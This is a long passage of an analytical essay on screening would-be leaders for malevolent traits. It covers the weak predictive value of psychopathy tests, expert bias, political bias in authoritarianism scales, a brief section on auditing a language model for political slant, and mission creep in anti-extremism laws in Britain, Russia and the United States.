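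Advocates of screening can answer that people who are flagged need not be excluded. A closer look at someone's past harms them much less than a ban, so a lower probability that they are malevolent can justify it. This is the most sensible use of an imperfect test, provided that the closer look does the person little harm. But what is officially only an examination can involve confinement, as it did for Yakov Vorontsov, who spent a month in a closed psychiatric ward in Kazakhstan.

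### How common psychopathy is

Calculating a test's positive predictive value requires a base rate, and the base rate of psychopathy varies greatly with the definition. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%. The figure was only 1.2% in studies that used the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. *Prevalence of psychopathy in a community sample of Spanish adults* (Sanz-García, Peña Fernández and colleagues, 2022) applied six definitions to personality questionnaires from 682 people. Around 0.55% had clinical psychopathy, and around 1.65% had a milder, subclinical form.

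The invented test would give very different results under these estimates:

| Estimate | Base rate | Share of flags that would be correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled studies, all instruments | 4.5% | 46% |
| Spanish adults, subclinical | 1.65% | 23% |
| Pooled studies, Psychopathy Checklist only | 1.2% | 18% |
| Spanish adults, clinical | 0.55% | 9% |

The Spanish figures are shaky because students recruited their own relatives and friends as participants, and because 0.55% of 682 is only about four people. But the range in the table comes mostly from disagreement about what counts as psychopathy, which a larger sample would not resolve.

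The pooled studies also found higher rates in organisations than in the community, and some research on particular groups has reported rates as high as 21%. The 10% rate assumed for candidates is therefore conceivable, though still an assumption. The Spanish researchers think many warnings about the number of psychopaths in society are alarmist.

### The Psychopathy Checklist in practice

The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised is the closest thing to a standard test for any of the dark traits. An examiner studies the person's records, usually conducts an interview, and scores each of 20 items as 0 (does not apply), 1 (applies to some extent) or 2 (applies). American examiners usually call someone a psychopath at 30 points or more out of 40, while many European countries use 25, according to *Female Psychopathy and Mortality*, a Finnish study. A person who scores 27 could therefore be labeled a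 psychopath in those countries but usually not in the United States.

Psychologists developed the checklist by studying prisoners, and three of its items concern juvenile delinquency, revoked parole and the variety of a person's crimes. A politician with a clean record would probably score zero on all three. The checklist may therefore miss the self-controlled malevolent people whom Althaus and Baumann consider the most dangerous.

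Researchers often measure how well such instruments predict violence by the "area under the curve", the probability that a randomly chosen person who later became violent had scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In the studies that Buchanan reviewed from the 1990s, the Psychopathy Checklist scored 0.72 and the VRAG 0.75. In later studies, these two and a similar instrument scored from 0.61 to 0.82. These instruments do better than chance but much worse than the invented test. The VRAG's score of 0.75 corresponded to a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 63%. If a test for malevolence performed like that at a base rate of 1%, it would flag 730 malevolent people and 36,630 innocent ones in a population of 100,000, so only 2% of the people it flagged would be malevolent.

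Past violence is one of the best predictors of future violence, so, as Buchanan points out, statistical instruments will never detect most people who act violently for the first time. Screening leaders has a similar difficulty, because a first-time candidate for president has no record of how he behaves with a president's power.

Examiners also have to agree on the score. They do in research studies, where raters train together and those who disagree too often get more training or leave. The usual measure of agreement is the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when differences in scores reflect real differences between the people assessed. Palo Alto University's *What Should Forensic Psychologists Know About PCL-R Training for Field Reliability Challenges* gives figures of 0.86 to 0.94 for research settings, but only 0.42 for a Belgian study in which different raters scored the same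 people in prison and in hospital. Among 558 offenders in Texas, about 32% of the variation in scores came from differences between examiners.

Agreement outside research is sometimes better. *Predicting Institutional Violence*, a study of Mexican prisoners, cites agreement values in practice from 0.45 to above 0.90. Training seems to help, since the Texas examiners who had attended a workshop differed less from one another, but there were only 11 of them, and Palo Alto University itself offers training. Training would not remove a political bias that all the examiners shared.

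### Experts who favour the side that hired them

In American trials over whether to keep sexual offenders confined after their sentences end, the state's experts have given much higher psychopathy scores than the defence's experts gave the same offenders. Lawyers may choose experts who tend to score high or low, so this doesn't prove that being hired changes an expert's judgement.

In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment to separate the two explanations. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists a free two-day workshop on the Psychopathy Checklist and the Static-99, a scale for sexual offenders that leaves less to the examiner's judgement. In return, the experts agreed to come back some weeks later for paid work on a large legal case, and 108 did. A real lawyer spoke to each of them for about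 15 minutes, telling half that he represented the prosecution and half that he represented the defence. All the experts then scored the same offenders from the same files.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave higher scores. The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the gap on the Psychopathy Checklist was about three points in each of the three main cases. In 29% of all possible pairs of opposing experts, the prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher than the defence's expert did, although ordinary measurement error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%. The effect was smaller on the Static-99.

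Only four of the 108 experts guessed that the case was not real. The experts' experience, specialty and attitude to sexual offenders did not explain the differences. When the researchers later sent the participants their scores, the participants generally thought that other kinds of expert were more vulnerable to the bias. Older experts suspected younger ones, and public employees suspected private practitioners. Murrie stressed in the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* that not everyone showed the effect.

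A three-point shift can matter a great deal near a cut-off. Suppose that harmless people's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points, and that 5% of them score above the limit. An examiner who added three points to every score would flag about 10% of them, twice as many. He could do this without lying or even realizing it. The experts in the experiment had only a short talk with a lawyer and a few hundred dollars at stake, whereas a psychologist whom a minister appoints to a permanent panel would have his career at stake.

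Scorers who don't know who hired them might avoid some of this bias, and Palo Alto University recommends such blinding where possible. Blinding would be hard to arrange for a national politician, because scorers would recognize her from her file.

### Britain's dangerous and severe personality disorder programme

According to Psychiatric Times (2021), Britain launched a programme in 2001 for people with "dangerous and severe personality disorder" at two high-security prisons and two high-security hospitals. In *Balancing Rights*, O'Loughlin calls it a compromise between the Home Office, which is responsible for public safety, and the Department of Health. Offenders would be detained to protect the public, and in exchange they would receive treatment meant to ease their distress and make them less dangerous.

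The UK government also wanted to change the law on detention. Its White Paper proposed new rules for patients who posed a serious risk to others. Most of them were defendants or convicted offenders, but a small number were held under civil powers. A draft bill followed in June 2002. Critics objected that it might allow people with personality disorders to be detained solely to protect the public. According to *Dangerous severe personality disorder* (2003), the government left the bill out of its plans for the next parliamentary session but still intended to bring it back.

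The Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, a British research charity, noted that there was no consensus on how to diagnose severe personality disorder. It quoted the psychiatrist Simon Wessely, who called antisocial personality disorder "doctor-speak for being a nasty piece of work". The Home Office replied that its definition was very tight, because the programme assessed only people with a history of violent or sexual offences linked to their disorder. But the pilot projects were supposed to work out the definition through their own assessments and research, so staff were selecting people before the definition was settled.

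Buchanan and Leese estimated in 2001 that the authorities would have to detain six people to prevent one of them from committing a violent crime. This "number needed to detain" is 1 divided by the positive predictive value, so six means that about 17% of those detained would have become violent. Buchanan's later review shows how the number changes with the base rate. For a test as accurate as the VRAG, it is about 3.5 when 17% of a group would become violent, between five and six when 10% would, and 15 when 3.6% would. The 3.6% rate comes from an American study that counted only serious violence over six months. The authorities must lock up more harmless people to prevent a rarer and more serious act, and a catastrophe caused by a malevolent leader is far rarer than an assault.

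The estimate of six detentions to prevent one crime concerned violent crime in general, not just murder, for which some people would accept that ratio. Five of the six would have lost their liberty for something they were never going to do. They could not have proved this, because a man in a secure hospital cannot show that he would have behaved well outside. Vollm later gathered 29 empirical papers and three long reports on the programme in *The dangerous and severe personality disorder experiment*, because it was still unclear what the research had found despite the large investment in it.

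### Questionnaires, candour and lying

Personality questionnaires are much cheaper than the Psychopathy Checklist, but the person being tested supplies all the answers. Suppose one item reads "I have enjoyed seeing a rival humiliated." Many decent people have felt this at least once, and a scrupulous one may admit it, while a skilled manipulator who wants the job will deny it.

A test that works well in research can fail when people lie. Suppose that a questionnaire flags 90% of malevolent people and 5% of harmless people when everyone answers honestly, and that 100,000 people take it, 1% of whom are malevolent. If four fifths of the malevolent people fake their answers successfully and the harmless people answer honestly, the test catches 180 malevolent people instead of 900. It still flags 4,950 harmless people, so fewer than 4% of the people it flags are malevolent.

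Defenders of questionnaires have several good replies. Harmless applicants also flatter themselves, which reduces the false flags, and if everyone exaggerates by a similar amount, their ranking still holds. People with strong dark traits often have some insight into those traits and will report them in anonymous surveys, where lying gains them nothing. Researchers can also make faking harder with forced-choice items, which ask people to choose between statements that sound equally flattering. Hard-to-fake measures, such as reaction-time tests, usually contain much more random error, so a questionnaire may predict an individual's behaviour better despite the lying.

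These replies justify using questionnaires in research, and perhaps as a small part of ordinary hiring. They are less convincing for high office, where the incentive to lie is strongest and the most worrying people are unusually good at lying. Some advocates of screening would rather measure physical reactions, such as changes in pupil size when a person sees someone suffering. These advocates concede that many known effects are small and suggest combining several measures, which works only if the measures' errors are independent.

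### How honest errors conceal dishonest ones

Suppose the test, run honestly, has flagged 5,850 people at a base rate of 1%, and a minister then has the results of 50 innocent opponents falsified to disqualify them. The number of innocent people on the list rises from 4,950 to 5,000, and the share of correct flags falls from 15.4% to 15.3%. An auditor who re-examined 200 people from the list would expect to find about 169 innocent people before the fraud and 169 or 170 after it. If the test had a specificity of 99.99%, it would have flagged only about ten innocent people, and 50 more would be obvious.

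Re-examining one victim would not expose the minister either. If independent psychologists found Lind harmless, the government could apologise for the error and point out that most people who fail the test are harmless. The American psychiatrists who cleared Pyotr Grigorenko in 1979 embarrassed the Soviet authorities because a finding of insanity was supposed to be reliable. One more mistake would not embarrass the government if everyone already knew that the test was wrong about 85% of the people who failed it.

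Auditors could instead check whether the test flags one party more than another. This would expose a crude purge, but a careful minister needs to remove only a few people. Applied honestly, the test flags 135 of the 1,000 candidates. Suppose that the government and opposition have equal numbers of candidates with equal chances of failing, and that the minister adds his five most dangerous rivals to the list. On average, the opposition would then have five more flagged candidates than the government. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about seven times in ten.

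False positives also protect malevolent candidates. A cruel and dishonest politician who fails the test can truthfully say that it often flags innocent people, and his supporters will have good reason to believe that he is innocent too.

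## Political bias in tests of authoritarian and malevolent character

The calculations so far assumed that harmless people of every party were equally likely to fail a test. But a test can flag more harmless people on one side than on the other, even if nobody tampers with the results, because some of its questions measure political opinions as well as character.

Someone who agrees that "people who can't support themselves deserve no help" may be callous, or may believe that welfare payments trap people in poverty. *Fact*'s question about Barry Goldwater's callousness had the same ambiguity.

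### The F-scale

*The Authoritarian Personality* (1950), by Theodor Adorno, Else Frenkel-Brunswik, Daniel Levinson and Nevitt Sanford, tried to explain why fascism appealed to ordinary people. It proposed that a harsh, hierarchical upbringing produced adults who clung to the strong and despised the weak. The researchers expected racists and antisemites to hide their views, so they built an indirect questionnaire, the F-scale (F for fascism), to find such people.

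*The Authoritarian Personality, 50 Years Later* (Martin, 2001) quotes a test statement that the country needs "fewer laws and agencies, and more courageous, tireless, devoted leaders". The statement combines two ideas, so a person who longs for a strong ruler might agree with it, but so might a conservative who simply dislikes regulation.

Agreement always raised a person's score, so the scale also gave higher scores to people who tend to agree with whatever they read. Suppose someone mildly agrees with every statement, answering 5 on a range from 1 to 7. If agreement always counts as authoritarian, he averages 5, above the midpoint of 4. If agreement counts as non-authoritarian on half the statements, his 5s on those become 3s, and he averages 4.

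Martin thinks critics have paid too much attention to the questionnaire and too little to how the researchers used the scores. The researchers called the top quarter of scorers "Highs" and left middle scorers out of most analyses. A quarter of any group will be Highs by this definition, however few authoritarians it contains. The researchers nevertheless treated Highs as a distinct kind of person and searched their life stories for defects, while showing little interest in the defects of low scorers. In almost all the analyses, the people who interpreted the interviews either knew who was a High or had read the whole interview before judging any part of it.

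The researchers chose a man they called Mack to illustrate the typical High. When Mack disagreed with the statement about devoted leaders, they decided that it probably described a truly submissive person too closely for him to accept it, so disagreeing counted against him just as agreeing would have. When he praised his father's attention to the children, they took this as wishful thinking and described the father as "distant", a word Mack had not used. Another High said that breaking a law was all right "if you don't harm anybody else". The researchers cited this as evidence that Highs depend on outside authorities to tell them right from wrong.

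In 1954 the sociologist Edward Shils objected that the F-scale missed authoritarians of the left. A disciplined communist might want to crush all opposition and still reject statements written with fascists in mind. At least one left-wing authoritarian did score high, a man who admired the Soviet Union and hated the former Republican president Herbert Hoover. Martin considers him a fairly consistent Stalinist, but the researchers presented him as an example of the "amazing irregularity" of high scorers' political views. They may have found left-wing authoritarians hard to imagine. According to *Clarifying the Structure and Nature of Left-Wing Authoritarianism* (Costello, Bowes and colleagues, 2020), early drafts of the book called the opposite of the authoritarian "the revolutionary personality", which the researchers later renamed "the democratic personality".

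Shils and others also complained that the book claimed to measure how people held their beliefs, such as how rigidly, but relied on evidence of what they believed. Martin accepts this criticism but sees a problem with measuring rigidity alone. Someone who fiercely insists that everybody should keep an open mind would then count as more rigid than someone who half-heartedly believes every problem has one true answer.

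### Scales for the right and the left

The psychologist Bob Altemeyer revived the subject in 1981 with a scale for right-wing authoritarianism, which he defined as a combination of submission to established authorities, aggression towards outsiders, and conventionalism (strict adherence to socially conservative norms). Martin credits him with some exemplary experiments and a far better scale than the F-scale. But conventionalism makes conservatism part of the definition. Among 834 American adults whom Costello and colleagues surveyed in 2020, scores on Altemeyer's scale correlated at 0.75 with socially conservative views. Social conservatism could therefore account statistically for more than half of the variation in scores (0.75² ≈ 0.56).

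Altemeyer also wrote a scale to measure left-wing authoritarianism. Hardly anyone scored above its midpoint, and he compared the left-wing authoritarian to the Loch Ness Monster: "an occasional shadow, but no monster". Costello and colleagues reply that researchers can't interpret a midpoint until they know how people usually score. If the statements are extreme enough, even a committed authoritarian will score below the midpoint.

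The researchers built their own index from 108 candidate statements, some suggested by outside experts. They tested three versions on six samples totaling more than 7,000 people and kept 39 statements in three groups of 13.

| Group | What it is meant to capture | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revolutionary aggression | A wish to overthrow and punish those in power | "We need to replace the established order by any means necessary." |
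| Anti-conventionalism | Moral certainty about progressive values and contempt for conservatives | "All political conservatives are fools." |
| Top-down censorship | A wish to use authority to suppress offensive opinions | "I should have the right not to be exposed to offensive views." |

The researchers tried to avoid statements that measured only left-wing ideology, because they did not want to "pathologize a specific ideology", but they did not entirely succeed. A person scores higher for disagreeing that "there is nothing wrong with Bible camps" or for wanting the law to make schools teach the history of racism. Many progressives who respect their opponents' rights would give those answers. A democrat living under a dictatorship would agree with another statement, "The current system is beyond repair." Pyotr Grigorenko might have agreed too, and his examiners called his wish to reform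 the Soviet Union a symptom.

Agreement raises the score on 34 of the 39 statements, so the index shares some of the F-scale's agreement bias. The imbalance was deliberate, because reversed statements often cluster together only because of their wording. The content also depends on local politics. *Shining the Light on Left-Wing Authoritarianism in Austria, Germany, and Switzerland* had to replace "Wall Street executives" with "bankers" and "Republican politicians" with "right-wing politicians".

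### Whether the two scales measure the same trait

Costello and colleagues argue that the scales share a core, which they call the "heart" of authoritarianism. It includes intolerance of people who differ, moral absolutism and a willingness to use state power to control behaviour. In the survey of 834 adults, they compared how each scale correlated with other measures, before and after removing the statistical effect of political ideology.

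| Measure | Left-wing index | Right-wing scale | Left-wing, ideology removed | Right-wing, ideology removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for autocratic rule by one's own side | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Excusing harm to political opponents | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Support for partisan violence | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Dogmatism | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

All the correlations are positive, which supports the idea of a common core. Some of them are weaker evidence than they look, because the index contains statements that approve of political violence, and anyone who agrees with those will probably support violence in a second questionnaire too. The correlation between left-wing authoritarianism and dogmatism rises to 0.50 only after controlling for ideology, so it mainly shows that left-wing authoritarians are more dogmatic than other people with similar politics.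 The abstract of the 2022 journal version of *Clarifying the structure and nature of left-wing authoritarianism* reports that they were less dogmatic and less rigid than right-wing authoritarians.

An experiment with 622 people tested both scales against behaviour instead of a second questionnaire. Participants chose 11 puzzles for a stranger, who they believed would win $35 by solving them all within ten minutes. They first saw a fake Facebook profile that showed the stranger was a political ally or opponent. On average they gave allies puzzles that should take 9.7 minutes and opponents puzzles that should take 13.7 minutes, which made the prize almost impossible to win. Left-wing and right-wing participants behaved alike. People who scored high on either scale were harsher to opponents and kinder to allies than low scorers were. After the researchers controlled for ideology, the left-wing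 index still predicted a little of this behaviour, but Altemeyer's scale had no detectable predictive power. In this experiment, his scale may have measured nothing relevant beyond conservative opinion. The researchers advise caution about that result.

They also found that people with high left-wing scores were more likely to have taken part in violence during the protests against police killings in the summer of 2020. However, only 19 participants had done so, and because the protests served a left-wing cause, they were a poor test of authoritarians on the right.

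Sceptics of left-wing authoritarianism have two main arguments. The first, summarised by Conway (2018), who disagrees with the sceptics, is that people on the right think more rigidly and that authoritarianism therefore doesn't apply consistently to the left. The second is that the new scales measure radicalism. PsyPost's *Does left-wing authoritarianism need to be re-examined?* describes Serbian researchers who wrote a broader left-wing scale and found that its scores did not correlate with general authoritarianism or with authoritarian views on bringing up children. People who wanted to censor right-wing ideas were, if anything, less authoritarian in general. Only hostility to hierarchy was linked to authoritarian aggression. The team concluded that both its own scale and Costello's capture radical leftist ideas more than authoritarianism.

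Measures of child-rearing values are meant to avoid politics. People taking one of them choose, for example, whether independence or respect for elders is more important in a child. But respect for elders is itself a traditional value, so a gentle religious conservative may score as more authoritarian than a ruthless revolutionary. The Serbian result could therefore mean that left-wing authoritarianism is rare, or that the comparison measure was better at detecting authoritarianism on the right.

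In *The curious case of left-wing authoritarianism*, Conway, McFarland, Costello and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides. They suggest that an authoritarian person's disposition may conflict with the anti-authoritarian norms of a movement they belong to. This would help explain why left-wing authoritarians were hard to find in Western democracies but not in the Soviet Union, where people with high authoritarianism scores tended to support the communist government.

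The evidence favours some core shared by left-wing and right-wing authoritarianism, but each scale mixes that core with so much political opinion that it would be unfair to judge an individual by either one. Costello and colleagues say they cannot tell from their results which side is more authoritarian, because the two sets of scores are probably not interchangeable. Emma Young, writing for the British Psychological Society, notes that they also do not claim the two are morally equivalent. A government that screened candidates with Altemeyer's scale alone would exclude mostly conservatives, and one that used Costello's index alone would exclude mostly people on the left. A government could therefore choose which side to exclude by choosing the questionnaire, and could cite published research in support of either choice.

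### How one biased item changes who fails

Psychologists use the term differential item functioning for a kind of bias in which people with the same amount of a trait tend to answer a test item differently because they belong to different groups. A difference between the groups' average scores does not prove this bias, since one group might really have more of the trait. Researchers have to compare people who have the trait to the same degree.

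Suppose a test of callousness has ten statements and flags anyone who agrees with six or more. A thousand harmless conservatives and a thousand harmless liberals take it. Nine of the statements are politically neutral, and in each group 20 people agree with at least six of them and 40 agree with exactly five. The tenth statement is "The government does too much for people who won't help themselves." Among the 40 people in each group who agree with exactly five neutral statements, 60% of the conservatives and 10% of the liberals also agree with the tenth.

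| | Flagged by the nine neutral items | Pushed over by the tenth | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 conservatives | 20 | 24 | 44 |
| 1,000 liberals | 20 | 4 | 24 |

The conservatives are no more callous than the liberals, but the test flags nearly twice as many conservatives. Replacing the tenth statement with one about sending bankers to prison could reverse the imbalance. One statement in ten has this much influence because a small change in score is enough to move people near the cut-off across it.

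To find such items, researchers match people from the two groups by their scores on the rest of the test and compare their answers to the suspect item. In the example, they would see that conservatives and liberals who agreed with five neutral statements differed sharply on the tenth. The method works much less well if most of the items lean the same way, because the matching scores are then biased too and a loaded item looks normal beside the others. Test designers therefore need evidence from outside the test, such as behaviour in the puzzle experiment.

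Costello and colleagues suspected this kind of bias in a questionnaire they had used themselves. Respondents rated how much they valued "conformity", which was explained as obedience, honouring parents and elders, self-discipline and politeness. The researchers thought this probably measured conformity to traditional norms in particular. Someone who insists that all his friends repeat the same progressive slogans could truthfully give it a low rating.

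### The correlation that pointed the wrong way

In 2012 Brad Verhulst, Lindon Eaves and Peter Hatemi reported in the *American Journal of Political Science* that people who scored higher on "psychoticism" were more conservative. Retraction Watch, a site that follows corrections to research, later explained that the result was backwards and the people with higher scores were more liberal.

Psychoticism is a trait in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's older model of personality. High scorers tend to be tough-minded, impulsive and fond of risk. Despite its name, the trait is not the same as psychosis or psychopathy. The questionnaire included questions about whether people would like others to be afraid of them, whether they would take drugs with strange effects, and whether they preferred to go their own way rather than follow rules. A liberal could score higher by answering yes to the last two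 without being at all cruel, so the corrected result does not show that liberals are more malevolent.

The *Corrigendum to The nature of the relationship between personality traits*, which corrects a 2010 article, explains that the codebook described the coding of the data backwards, so the researchers read high numbers as conservative answers when they were liberal ones. They repeated the error in three later papers, the last published in 2015.

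Steven Ludeke found the error as a graduate student, when he was reading other work on people who exaggerate their own virtues and saw that these papers had also reversed the trait's political direction. His adviser wrote to Hatemi in July 2012 to suggest that the attitude scales were backwards. The corrections began to appear three years later, after Ludeke and a colleague had written a paper about the error. Verhulst and Hatemi said they had found the source of the error only by going back to the original copies of the data.

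Hatemi told Retraction Watch that the direction did not matter, because the papers argued that personality does not cause political attitudes, and "none of our papers actually give a damn about whether it's plus or minus". That defends the papers' main argument, although the statistician Andrew Gelman also found the causal analysis unconvincing. But other researchers had cited the 2012 article 45 times, and Ludeke pointed out that the reversed figures were among the largest correlations between personality and politics ever reported. After the correction, a *New York Post* headline distorted the findings in a new way by announcing that, according to science, it was liberals who were psychotic.

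### Researchers' own politics

Surveys of American social psychologists have found far more liberals than conservatives. This imbalance might affect their results, and the reversed correlation looks at first like proof that it does. The 2012 article stated an expectation that psychoticism would go with conservative attitudes, so the wrong result matched it and gave no reason to check the codebook.

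But the same mistake also made liberals look worse, because the article wrongly reported that they were more neurotic and more inclined to claim virtues they lacked. Both traits were in fact more common among conservatives. A researcher who wanted to flatter liberals would not have chosen that error. The authors also had a theoretical reason for their expectation, because they believed that psychoticism goes with authoritarianism. The case is therefore weak evidence of partisanship, though it is good evidence that an expected result can escape scrutiny for years.

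The choice of research topics gives stronger evidence of an imbalance. Costello and colleagues found 12,700 results on Google Scholar for "right-wing authoritarianism" and 635 for "left-wing authoritarianism". The first of the 635 was a 1980 paper, *The Myth of Left-wing Authoritarianism*. Sceptics can reply that researchers write less about something they have looked for and not found. Costello and colleagues compare the situation to defining a mental disorder by studying only men, then concluding from that definition that women rarely have it.

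Martin puts more of the blame on method. In his view, the F-scale researchers went wrong because they set out to confirm that a type of person they considered dangerous existed, and looked for faults only in that type. Conservative researchers who studied only revolutionaries could make the same mistake. This should worry advocates of screening for malevolence, who also start with a dangerous type and look for ways to recognise it.

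The critics of this research are academics, and they found many of its errors through ordinary scholarly work, which is reassuring about the field in the long run. But a candidate removed from the ballot in 2012 because of a reversed scale would have had to wait until 2015 for the correction.

### Dark traits on the left and right

Althaus and Baumann report that dark traits are associated with political extremism in general, including support for violence for ideological goals. This fits the American surveys, in which psychopathic meanness and disinhibition had almost the same relationship with left-wing authoritarianism as with right-wing authoritarianism. The revolutionary part of the left-wing index was associated with low agreeableness and low honesty-humility, two ordinary traits that some psychologists consider the core of the dark factor. Coldheartedness, however, was associated with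 "social dominance orientation", a preference for some groups to dominate others, but not with left-wing authoritarianism.

These results concern people with authoritarian attitudes, so they don't show whether the average left-wing voter has more dark traits than the average right-wing voter. A related measure, willingness to deny rights to political opponents, did not differ significantly between 256 left-leaning and 179 right-leaning Americans.

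Althaus and Baumann write in a footnote that they expect malevolent leaders, on average, to prefer policies that increase social and economic inequality, because dark traits correlate with social dominance orientation. This may be true, but an examiner could easily reverse the reasoning and treat a candidate's support for tax cuts as a sign of psychopathy. Psychopathy is rare, so most people who support tax cuts are not psychopaths, even if psychopaths are more likely to support them. Some questionnaires make this mistake more likely. Half of the items on the standard scale for social dominance orientation concern equality between groups and policies that affect it. Costello and colleagues used only the other half, which concerns dominance.

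### Checking a language model for the same bias

A government or company could use a language model to rate people's speeches or posts for extremism or dark traits. The model could have the same fault as a biased questionnaire, and auditors could test for this by changing only the politics of a text. Costello and colleagues took this approach with the Facebook profiles in their study. They wrote left-wing and right-wing versions with the same layout and had 830 people judge them before choosing three pairs.

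Suppose auditors give a model 1,000 such pairs, and it calls 80 of the left-wing versions extremist but 50 of the right-wing ones. If the pairs match, the gap of 30 comes from the cause, not from how the writer pursues it. Writing matched pairs is the hard part, because a call to "take back the streets" may be a threat from one movement and a slogan from another. People of different politics would have to agree beforehand that the two versions were equally extreme.

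A model trained on the judgements of people who share a political slant could reproduce that slant. Asking it to rate each text many times would not remove the slant, just as adding more experts who all dislike a leader would not make his average rating fairer.

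## How powers against extremists and catastrophic threats spread to other targets

A biased test of character does little harm until officials have the power to act on its result. Laws against malevolent leaders are still proposals, but many countries have laws that let officials act against terrorists and extremists before they do harm. Officials often extend these powers to people and purposes beyond the threat that justified them, a process called mission creep.

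### How a power spreads

Mission creep usually starts with a rare and frightening threat. In November 1974 bombs in Birmingham killed 21 people and injured 180. A week later the British government introduced the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Bill. The home secretary, Roy Jenkins, did not think anyone would want its exceptional powers to last longer than necessary, and at first Parliament reviewed them every six months. Twenty-five years later the powers were still in force, and another home secretary, Jack Straw, was proposing to make them permanent. In a parliamentary debate on the proposal (Hansard, 1999), Kevin McNamara, who had supported the 1974 bill, recalled his "stupidity" in believing it would last only six months.

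Ministers had good reasons to keep renewing the powers. More than 2,000 people had died from terrorism in the United Kingdom in the meantime, and Straw argued the toll would have been higher without the powers. But nobody could count the attacks they had prevented. Renewal became the default because a quiet year could be taken as evidence that the powers worked, and a violent year as evidence that the country needed them.

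A vague definition lets officials reach new targets without a new law from Parliament. Straw's bill covered domestic groups, and it applied to serious damage to property as well as violence against people. The Conservative MP Douglas Hogg asked why people who broke into a mink farm to free the animals should count as terrorists. Straw answered that in practice the bill was about the threat of serious violence, though he admitted there was "a fine dividing line". He also said he knew of no evidence that could bring Greenpeace remotely within it. Jeremy Corbyn asked what a future home secretary might do, and Straw repeated his assurance about Greenpeace and pointed to a new appeal commission. The Independent's leading article *Mr Straw has taken a blunderbuss to the fight against terrorism* said Straw himself was unlikely to use the powers against Greenpeace, "but a future Home Secretary might".

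Straw had a reasonable case for a broad law. A religious cult had released nerve gas on the Tokyo underground, and a law written only for Irish and international terrorism would not have covered a British cult that planned the same thing. He had also raised the threshold from "violence" to "serious violence". But any definition broad enough to cover unfamiliar threats will probably also cover some people who pose no threat.

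Secret evidence makes mistakes harder to correct, because the accused cannot answer what they have not seen. Banning organisations also makes it easier to extend a power to new targets. A prosecutor normally has to prove what each defendant did or planned, but once a group is banned, the prosecutor only has to prove that the defendant belonged to it or supported it. One order can make thousands more people liable to prosecution.

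### Russia's extremism law

Russia adopted its law on countering extremist activity in July 2002, during the second Chechen war and a wave of racist attacks by skinheads. The law defined extremism to include terrorism, the violent overthrow of the constitution, and inciting social discord if this involved violence or calls for violence. By 2007 parliament had removed that condition, so inciting social discord counted as extremism even when it had no connection to violence. The definition also covered propaganda that people are superior because of their religion. In 2012 the Venice Commission, a panel of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, criticised the law's definitions as too broad.

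Many religions teach that only their followers have found the truth. Jehovah's Witnesses say so openly, and they refuse military service on principle. In April 2017 the Russian Supreme Court banned their national centre and 395 local organisations as extremist. Two years later a court in Oryol sentenced Dennis Christensen, a Danish builder, to six years in prison for organising his congregation's activities.

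Alexei Navalny was Russia's best-known opposition politician, and his Anti-Corruption Foundation published investigations into officials' wealth. On 9 June 2021, after closed hearings, a Moscow court declared the foundation and his network of regional offices extremist. Five days earlier, President Vladimir Putin had signed a law that barred founders and leaders of extremist organisations from standing for election for five years, even if they had left those posts before a court banned the organisation. A parliamentary election was due that September. As in the invented case of the mayor Marta Lind, the extremist label took rivals off the ballot through a legal procedure.

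In November 2023 Russia's Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement", which has no leaders, address or list of members. The hearing was closed and nobody appeared for the defence. Because the movement had no defined membership, the police could treat almost any sign of sympathy as support for it. Early in 2024 a court in Nizhny Novgorod jailed a woman for five days over rainbow-coloured earrings.

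Drift and deliberate abuse both played a part. The officials who widened the definition of extremism in 2007 may not have been thinking of Navalny, but when the Kremlin wanted to destroy his organisation, it already had a law that covered non-violent groups.

### Secret searches in the United States

American police normally have to tell people when they search their homes. Section 213 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, lets a judge authorise secret searches, with the owner notified later. Civil rights groups protested at the time, pointing out that the FBI could already search secretly in terrorism cases under an older surveillance law (Common Dreams, 2014). In 2003 the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the section authorised such searches in "run-of-the-mill criminal investigations".

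Congress later required the courts' administrators to publish yearly figures, and the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* covers every year since 2007. Mark Jaycox of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sorted the requests by type of offence:

| Year to September | All requests | Drug cases | Terrorism cases | Share for terrorism |
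|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,970 | 3,034 | 37 | 0.9% |
| 2011 | 6,775 | 5,093 | 31 | 0.5% |
| 2013 | 11,129 | 9,401 | 51 | 0.5% |

Police and prosecutors made 7,159 more requests in 2013 than in 2010. Drug cases accounted for 6,367 of the increase and terrorism cases for 14. The totals include requests to extend an earlier delay, so they overstate the number of searches.

These figures do not show that anyone broke the law. Judges had to approve the requests, and delaying notice of a search may keep a drug dealer from destroying evidence. Congress had never limited Section 213 to terrorism, and some courts had allowed delayed notice before 2001. According to Jaycox, the section turned a fairly rare exception into standard procedure. Fear of terrorism helped pass a change in ordinary policing that Congress might have examined more sceptically if it had been proposed separately. Legislators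 debating a law against malevolent leaders should therefore check what its text permits, because speeches about Hitler and Stalin will not limit how officials use it.

### Britain's ban on Palestine Action

Huda Ammori and Richard Barnard founded Palestine Action in 2020 to attack companies that supply Israel's armed forces, chiefly the British subsidiary of the weapons manufacturer Elbit Systems. Under the Terrorism Act 2000, which Straw's bill became, the home secretary may ban an organisation that she believes is "concerned in terrorism". The act's definition of terrorism includes serious damage to property if the aim is to advance a political cause and to influence the government or intimidate the public, which is the problem Hogg had raised with the mink farm.

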